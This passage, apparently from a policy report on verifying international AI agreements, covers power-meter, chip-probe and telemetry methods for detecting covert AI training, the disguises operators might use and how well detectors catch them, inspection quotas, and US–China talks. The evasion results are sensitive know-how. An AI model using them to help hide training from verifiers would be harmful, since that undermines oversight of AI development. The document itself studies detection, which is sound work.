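The comparison reverses for small sites. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws roughly as much power as the one-bomb centrifuge plant, and the 16-chip sites in Rahman's simulation of distributed training would draw less. A small centrifuge plant can produce a bomb on its own, but no single AI site of that size could do what a large data center does.

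Equipment raises different doubts in nuclear and AI verification. Analysts argued for two years about whether Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges or rockets. An Nvidia H100 is clearly an AI chip, so a verifier that finds a hidden shipment of them knows what they are, but may not know whether they are meant for a prohibited use, because companies buy such chips by the million for legal purposes.

The operator of an AI site has the advantage of speed. Iran worked on Fordow for at least three years without installing a centrifuge, which gave intelligence agencies time to collect evidence and change their minds. Inspectors took six months to reach Natanz after the exiles named it, whereas xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in four months.

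## Whether signals can tell training from other computing

A verifier that has found a large data center and knows it is full of AI chips still has to find out whether anyone is using them to train a model. Satellite images and monthly electricity use can't show this. But power use follows a different pattern over time during training than during other computing, and in 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether a sensor could detect the difference.

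### Why training makes power rise and fall

To train a large model, a company splits each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the model should change to fit its share of the data. The chips then exchange their results, update the model and start the next batch. No chip can go on until the exchange ends, so they compute and wait in unison. Engineers call this synchronous training, and it makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm.

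The swings can be large. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents power equipment for training sites, reports that an Nvidia H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds when the chips stop computing to communicate. A drop of that size would take a 35 MW load down to 7 MW. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a training site with a smaller drop of about 30%. They set the cycle at about one second because grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations at roughly that rate. Measurements cited in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) show a wider range, from one swing every second to one every tens of seconds.

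Serving users produces no such rhythm. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips that switch between processing a prompt (high power), generating the answer (lower power) and sitting idle. They switch as requests arrive, which happens at irregular times. Servers also handle different requests, so their ups and downs in power partly cancel out. The total swing of 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one chip if they train in step, but only about √10,000, or 100, times as large if they work independently.

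### A meter on the site's power supply

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data centers to test whether a power meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In half of the simulations, one large training run made up 90% of the computing load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the other half, the large job served users instead.

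The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. One slow chip delays all the others, and overheating or network congestion can change the pace for anything from seconds to hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the training runs when the pace was steady, but only 23% when it wandered substantially. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes:

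1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. The strength is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the frame's median.
3. Find the path through the frames with the highest score, where score = (sum of strengths along the path − number of frequency steps it jumps) ÷ number of frames.
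4. Flag the five-minute window if the score is above a level that only 1% of windows without the large training run exceed.

A real training rhythm gets a high score because it is strong in every frame and its frequency changes only a little between frames. Random peaks are scattered over many frequencies, so a path that connects them loses points for jumping.

When the operator wasn't trying to hide, the method flagged at least 96% of windows with the large training run, even at the greatest drift tested. This is within four percentage points of the Neyman–Pearson limit, the best any test could do with the same data. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second lowered it to 32%, because the average over a complete cycle hardly changes from one cycle to the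 next. Ordinary billing readings usually cover a quarter of an hour or more, so they would be useless here.

All these results come from synthetic data. The training simulations use Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements. Ko and Zhu could compare it with real sites only qualitatively, because companies keep facility-scale data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of serving themselves and haven't checked it against measured power. They also searched only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, which excludes the slowest runs in the H100 measurements. A verifier could use longer frames to look for slower cycles.

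### Pooling the evidence over a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window still produces many false alarms, because a day has 288 windows. A site that only served users would have about 2.9 false alarms a day, and a 94% chance of at least one. Across 500 data centers, the earlier estimate of how many exist above 10 MW, that would be about 1,440 false alarms a day, more than any inspectorate could follow up.

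The verifier could instead count flagged windows over a whole day and investigate only sites with ten or more. If the windows are independent, a site without a large training run has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching ten flags in a day. An undisguised training run would produce about 276.

Kimpson and colleagues use a more sensitive test that can stop at any time. For each window they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 comparison windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

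factor = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

The test multiplies the factors from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with a middling score has a *p* of 0.5 and a factor of about 0.7, so it slightly weakens the case for training. A window that outscores all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two of these at the start would raise an alarm. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm at a site stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

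Pooling also helps against operators who disguise their training. In 43 of 46 combinations of disguise and strength, the method flagged at least 95% of windows. The most effective disguise tested hid 73% of windows, but the pooled test detected 87% of those runs within a day. Another disguise hid 55% of windows, and the pooled test detected every run that used it within six hours.

Watching for longer would catch few of the runs that escaped detection. Of 200 runs with the most effective disguise, 26 were still undetected after a day, and for 25 of those the evidence didn't grow on average. The method flagged some runs in 2% of windows or fewer. That is at most about six flags a day, which is hard to tell from the three at an innocent site.

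Disguising training takes much more computing, however. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues on a model with only 30 million parameters, the more effective of two disguises required 93% more computing to produce an equally good model, and the other required 267% more. Retuning the training reduced the 93% to 81%. With a 93% increase, a three-month run would take nearly six months on the same hardware, which would also give the verifier more time to find other evidence. The increase could be quite different for a very large model.

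### Other loads with a regular rhythm

Pooling removes random false alarms, but the method could still flag an innocent load with a steady rhythm all day, because the meter detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues mention several possible lookalikes, including bulk jobs that run a finished model on large amounts of data, servers that only process prompts, and non-AI programs that repeat the same calculation. The chips' own power controls can also oscillate.

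Suppose that 10 of the 500 data centers are training sites, so the odds that any given one is a training site start at 1 to 49. With a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an alarm from the pooled test has a likelihood ratio of 870 and raises those odds to about 18 to 1. But if 10 of the other 490 data centers have loads with a training-like rhythm, the verifier would get alarms at about 9 training sites and 10 or 11 others, so the odds after an alarm would be slightly worse than even. Nobody appears to have measured how common such loads are.

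A verifier could keep a list of regular patterns at each site that are known to have innocent causes, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors. It would need access to the hardware to make the list. A meter alone would not be enough if the rules allowed small training runs, because those produce regular patterns too.

The opposite problem is a training site whose rhythm doesn't reach the meter. Large power swings can destabilise the grid, so companies are developing equipment to smooth them. With EasyRider, the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds instead of suddenly dropping by 80%. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) shows that simple, linear smoothing doesn't change the load's basic frequency, but the remaining swing may be too weak to detect. A site could have this equipment for good reasons, so the absence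 of a rhythm at the grid connection is weak evidence that nobody is training there. A verifier could put its meter between the equipment and the chips, but if the equipment is inside the racks, the meter has to go inside the building.

### Sensors and readings at the chip

A sensor next to a chip can detect details that are lost in a whole site's power draw. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. Their program sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

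The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model. Power dips because the speed of the chip's memory limits this step. The dip occurs on a single chip, so the probe doesn't depend on thousands of chips working in sync.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. Their program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for this disguise, so it may work less well against others.

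Nvidia's chips also report their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second from nine types of chip, over 1,404 runs. They distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips and no training would have about 300 chips wrongly flagged at any time, so this method needs pooling as well. The detection rate was 43–87% against the hardest disguises, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector.

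These readings are very easy to collect, but the operator controls the software that reports them and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to a hostile operator only if the chips have tamper-resistant reporting, which would need new security features. Their method is better suited to rented chips, where the cloud company controls the reporting and the customer is the suspect. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting a run split among several accounts requires that cloud companies can already recognise training. They note that the companies already record energy use and the network traffic between servers.

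*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a chip is doing its declared work, rather than trying to recognize training directly. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records its supply current during that work, and a program then flags any current that looks different. On one H200, the program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring every chip at a 10,000-chip site would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain, however, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

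An alarm from this monitor means the work wasn't declared, not that it was training. The method also depends on a complete and honestly made reference recording. With one faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

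### How much computation took place

Some proposed rules limit the number of operations in a training run, so a verifier may also need to know how much computing a site has done. In principle, the total energy could reveal this:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The verifier can measure only the total electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly depending on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it varied twofold with the data and memory use. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a small number of high-energy operations or a much larger number of low-energy ones.

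Kimpson and colleagues express their result as the amount of hidden work that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format. In their worst case the share is 1.16, even if the verifier has confirmed the format of the declared work. It can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. Here, declared work fills 42% of the machine's capacity and hidden work uses the other 58% at twice the speed. That is a theoretical ceiling, but in test runs they hid a share of 0.41 without using more energy than honest work could have used.

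The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work on similar chips at a known clock speed, but there is no deployable way to confirm the clock speed yet. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's overhead, it falls to 0.059. If that figure applied to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the verifier still couldn't rule out hidden work equal to the output of 5,900 of them. The measurements come from single chips, and how to calculate the ceiling for a whole site is still an open problem.

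### What network taps would add

The data that chips send one another are more direct evidence of training than their power use. During training, chips exchange calculated changes to the model, which is unnecessary when they answer users. A device called a network tap can copy this traffic for inspection.

Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the connections of individual chips. Taps on network cards and switches would be easier to install but would reveal less. They would record random samples of the traffic, which the verifier could compare with a rerun of the declared work. If an operator trained a model on chips it had declared were serving users, the samples shouldn't match the rerun. Encryption between the chips could make the samples unreadable.

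Operators would object to handing over their models and customers' data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design that gives the verifier only hashes, short codes that are calculated from the data and would change if the data changed. The operator keeps the data and later supplies it to a secure computing cluster, where the verifier can have it checked without reading it. The design covers traffic that enters and leaves the data center. Extra taps on the internal network could capture the numbers the chips use in their calculations.

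An agreement could restrict the traffic instead of inspecting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections out of each group of chips (128, for example) so that text can get through but the much larger exchanges needed for training can't. The verifier would then have less need to classify the work. This protection would weaken as developers learned to train with less frequent exchanges.

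### What each method needs and what works from outside

| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Usable from outside the fence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast meter on the site's supply | A repeating schedule | The power line into the site | Possibly, at a substation |
| Probe on a chip's cables | Training, serving or non-AI work | Inside each monitored server | No |
| Chip's own readings | Training or other work | Readings that the operator can't falsify | No |
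| Comparison with recorded work | Declared or undeclared work | Inside the server, with a witnessed recording | No |
| Total energy | A loose limit on hidden work | A meter and a confirmed declaration; reruns for a tighter limit | Not without the operator's declaration |
| Network taps | What the chips exchanged | The site's internal network | No |

Only the rhythm in the site's power draw has a realistic chance of being useful from outside. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for it in the measurements grid operators collect from substations. If several campuses train one model in step, their loads should share a rhythm, which could help a verifier connect sites that look unrelated. But substation measurements often arrive only every few seconds, too slowly for Kimpson and colleagues' method, so the grid operator might have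 to install faster instruments.

Power oscillations can travel a long way. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation that reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. It repeated every four seconds, which is probably close to a natural frequency of the grid. A training rhythm that repeats every second might fade much sooner. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes a lack of real-world data on fluctuations in data centers' demand. Nobody seems to have shown that a distant sensor could pick out one training site.

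Metering a substation also requires the utility's help. In a hostile country, a verifier would therefore probably need an informant, or permission to enter, to learn whether the chips were training a model.

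## From a short list to an inspection and a finding

Governments limit how often inspectors can enter their sites, because every visit also lets a rival look around. Treaties often set an annual quota. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year at places the other side had declared.

### How long the list can be

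In the worked example, imagery and power data narrowed 10,000 buildings to 57, about 7 of them training sites. With a quota of ten inspections a year, the verifier would need almost six years to visit all 57. An operator could build a site and finish a forbidden model years before inspectors arrived.

The verifier therefore has to limit its short list to the number of buildings it can inspect in the time available. If it needs an answer within a year, ten inspections allow a list of at most ten buildings.

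| Inspections a year | Years to visit all 57 | Training sites found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 57 | 1 | 7.2 |

The last column assumes that the verifier also has network data and first inspects the ten buildings that all three channels flagged. Ten more inspections would then add only half a training site on average. Without network data, twenty inspections would find about 2.5 training sites, so adding network data helps more than doubling the inspection quota.

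If power data repeated 80% of imagery's false alarms, however, ten inspections would find only about one training site even with network data.

### Why some inspections should be random

A verifier that always starts at the top of its list gives operators a reason to be further down, where they know that no inspector is coming. The verifier can remove that certainty by choosing some sites at random:

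| Use of ten inspections | Chance of a visit, site with all three flags | Chance of a visit, site with only imagery and power flags | Training sites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten best-ranked buildings | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Eight of those ten, two at random from the other 47 | 80% | 4% | 4.1 |
| Five of those ten, five at random from the other 47 | 50% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Ten at random from all 57 | 18% | 18% | 1.3 |

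The last column counts operators who haven't adapted to the verifier's habits. If all operators could choose their rank freely, the bottom row would be the best policy, because no place on the list would be safer than another. In practice, a less conspicuous site is likely to be smaller or more expensive, so a verifier would probably want a policy between the extremes.

Whether a 4% chance deters anyone depends on the stakes. An operator that cares only about its expected gain will stay out if

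chance of detection > gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if caught)

At 4.3% a year, the loss would have to be more than 22 times the gain. A site that operates for five years has about a 20% chance of a visit, so a loss of just over four times the gain is enough. Random inspections are therefore a better deterrent against long projects than against a single training run.

Two random visits a year would give each of the 9,943 buildings that aren't on the list only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of inspection that year. But cheaper checks can be random too. If the verifier bought power records for 500 buildings chosen at random from the 9,491 that imagery hadn't flagged, it would have about a 4% chance of flagging any given training site among the 9,491, without using any of its quota.

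### Three inspections or seven

The best-known argument over an inspection quota came near the end of the nuclear test ban negotiations. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

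The leaders' published letters support much of this. On December 19, 1962, Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy two to three inspections a year, and wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, but Kennedy took it as a first bid.

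The United States had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections. It lowered the number partly because seismic research under Project Vela suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so a compromise on five inspections might not have saved the wider ban.

To illustrate the difference between three and seven inspections with an invented case, suppose the Soviet Union had 70 doubtful tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose among the 70 at random. Three inspections would have had a 20% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have had a 42% chance. Seven would have been better, but no seismologist could have told Kennedy whether 42% was enough.

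### How sure to be before acting

A verifier faces the same judgement whenever it decides what to do about a suspicious building. If it acts and is wrong, it pays the cost of a mistaken accusation. If it holds back and is wrong, it pays the cost of a missed site. Acting has the lower expected cost when

chance that it is a training site > cost of a wrong accusation ÷ (cost of a wrong accusation + cost of a missed site)

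If missing a training site is as bad as acting on a site that isn't one, the verifier should act when the probability that the site is used for training is above 50%. The threshold drops to 10% if missing a training site is nine times as bad.

A wrong accusation can do much more harm than wasting a trip. Inspectors may see an innocent company's secrets, the accused state may leave the agreement, and other governments may take the next warning less seriously. At Kumchang-ri, the United States spent months negotiating access to tunnels that turned out to be empty. The harm from missing a site depends on what the site can do. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents might give a rival a dangerous lead, while one just above a strict reporting limit might change very little.

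Different responses also carry different costs. Here a missed training site costs 100 units, and the other costs are equally invented:

| Response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Chance needed | Buildings in the example that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 2 | 2% | 103 |
| Inspect | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| Require a temporary pause | 50 | 33% | 10 |
| Accuse publicly | 400 | 80% | 0 |

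These thresholds, unlike the ranking, depend on how many training sites there are. If only one of the 10,000 buildings were a training site, a building with all three flags would barely qualify for an inspection and fall far short of the threshold for a pause.

Voting rules can set a threshold without anyone stating a probability. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes on a council of 51 states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state can demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that a low legal threshold doesn't remove the political risk of accusing another state.

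### Steps between suspicion and accusation

Baker and colleagues favour responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with requests for clarification, then closer checks, then temporary pauses. Each step gives the verifier more evidence before it risks a more serious mistake.

Asking operators for clarification takes little effort and can shorten the list a lot. Suppose 90% of innocent operators can document what their building is for, and 20% of operators running secret training sites can give a convincing false story. If the verifier wrote to all 57 operators, about 11 would fail to give a satisfactory answer, which is close to one year's quota. About 6 of those 11 would be running training sites. The letters would warn the guilty operators, so the verifier might want to collect its images and power records first.

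Some innocent operators will refuse to answer, particularly if the building is military. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second option seems safer because the verifier can penalise a refusal without claiming to know what is inside.

Closer checks might include more frequent images, questions to chip suppliers or a meter on the power line. If those checks are inconclusive, a temporary pause would stop any forbidden work while inspectors investigate. Thermal satellites could help confirm that the machines are off. The pause is reversible but can be expensive. An innocent operator whose 100,000 H100-equivalents each earn $2 an hour would lose about $67 million in two weeks. An agreement could promise compensation, which would also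 discourage frivolous requests.

A pause becomes more dangerous if one government can impose it remotely through features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That requirement would slow a justified response as well as a mistaken one.

### What inspectors could establish

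Inspectors who find a building full of AI chips may still be unable to show that anyone trained a model there. An operator can stop a training run in minutes but would need much longer to remove thousands of chips.

The wording of the rule therefore affects how easily inspectors can reach a finding. If operators must report every large cluster, inspectors who count 10,000 unreported AI chips have found a violation, whatever the chips were doing. Daley considers a different rule, under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow monitoring of it. Owning the chips would not break this rule, so inspectors would need evidence of what the chips had been used for.

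Daley proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat governed by both countries would compare a narrow set of these records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, which means entry under conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The parties would decide beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what would follow.

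A secret site probably wouldn't keep honest records, so adding a duty to report clusters to Daley's rule would help in the search for undeclared sites. Inspectors also need a third possible finding, "inconclusive", besides compliance and violation. It would apply when a building contains AI chips below the reporting limit and no usable records, and the verifier can then return to closer checks.

### Assurance and secrets

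Daley's main concern is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that lets one state confirm another's compliance can also expose weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. If the states restrict access to hide those weaknesses, they leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

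Better analysis adds to the difficulty, because AI tools that detect more violations can also infer more about everything else in the data. For example, a verifier might install a fast power meter only to find out whether a site is training a model, but later software might use the same readings to estimate how efficiently the developer trains. An operator would then have to consider what someone could learn in five years from data collected today.

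Supporters of confidential checks can answer part of this objection well. If a device inside the site analyses the readings and reports only whether the work matches the declaration, the verifier never receives the raw data, and better software can't extract much from a yes or no. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to checks that could protect models, data and code in this way. They also recommend that the parties extensively vet and constrain any network taps and sensors.

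The yes-or-no reply depends on equipment that both sides trust, and much of that equipment has not been built or properly tested. The reply also gives inspectors little to work with if the operator disputes it. To settle the dispute, they would need to see more, which would give the operator more reason to object.

Confidential checks help least with undeclared sites, where no approved device is in place. Inspectors have to enter an unfamiliar building whose location or purpose may itself be a legitimate military secret. Managed access can limit what they see, but the visit still reveals something. Daley's argument is therefore strongest for undeclared sites.

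Daley also acknowledges that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. He assumes both countries value early warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give that warning, however well the checks protected its secrets.

### Evidence a state cannot show

Sometimes a government is confident about a site because of an informant or an intercepted message. It can't show this evidence to other governments without endangering the source, so they may reach a different conclusion about the site.

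Suppose a building has even odds of being a training site. An intelligence agency gives its informant's report a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability to 95%. Its allies hear only that the agency has a reliable source. If they give that assurance a ratio of 2, their estimate rises to 67%. If the threshold for a public accusation is 80%, the agency's government would be ready to accuse, but its allies would not.

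The government can instead use the secret to decide where to look, then collect evidence it can show. An informant's tip might lead it to look up the permits for one address or buy commercial images of the building, much as the IAEA bought its own radar image of Al Kibar.

An inspection quota also helps if a state can use it without giving reasons, because the state can use one of its ten visits to inspect the building the informant reported and keep the report secret. Random inspections would help hide the reason for the visit, but only a little. An operator with one secret site knows how unlikely a random visit was, and may start looking for the informant.

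Several governments that report the same suspicion may also be relying on one person. The verifier could ask them to check with each other whether their sources overlap and report only the answer. It would have to trust that answer, but it wouldn't need to know any names.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China dialogue announced in September 2026 doesn't appear to include any verification. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue and the accompanying incident channel. Neither description mentions inspections, declarations of data centers or limits on training, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) doesn't mention them either.

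China's Commerce Ministry said the first round of talks took place during economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led that round, and gave November 27 as the date of the next one. Neither government seems to have published any results from the November round by early December.

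The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's stated plans for the dialogue, under which the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Sharing testing methods doesn't let either country check which models the other has trained.

The incident channel could eventually carry requests for clarification, the mildest of the graded responses. A government worried about a building could use it to ask, although nothing in the announced terms obliges the other to answer. Even reporting incidents, which is a narrower task, needs rules that don't seem to exist yet. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling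 each other. He also thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

Distrust would make anything stronger difficult. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as nearly theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
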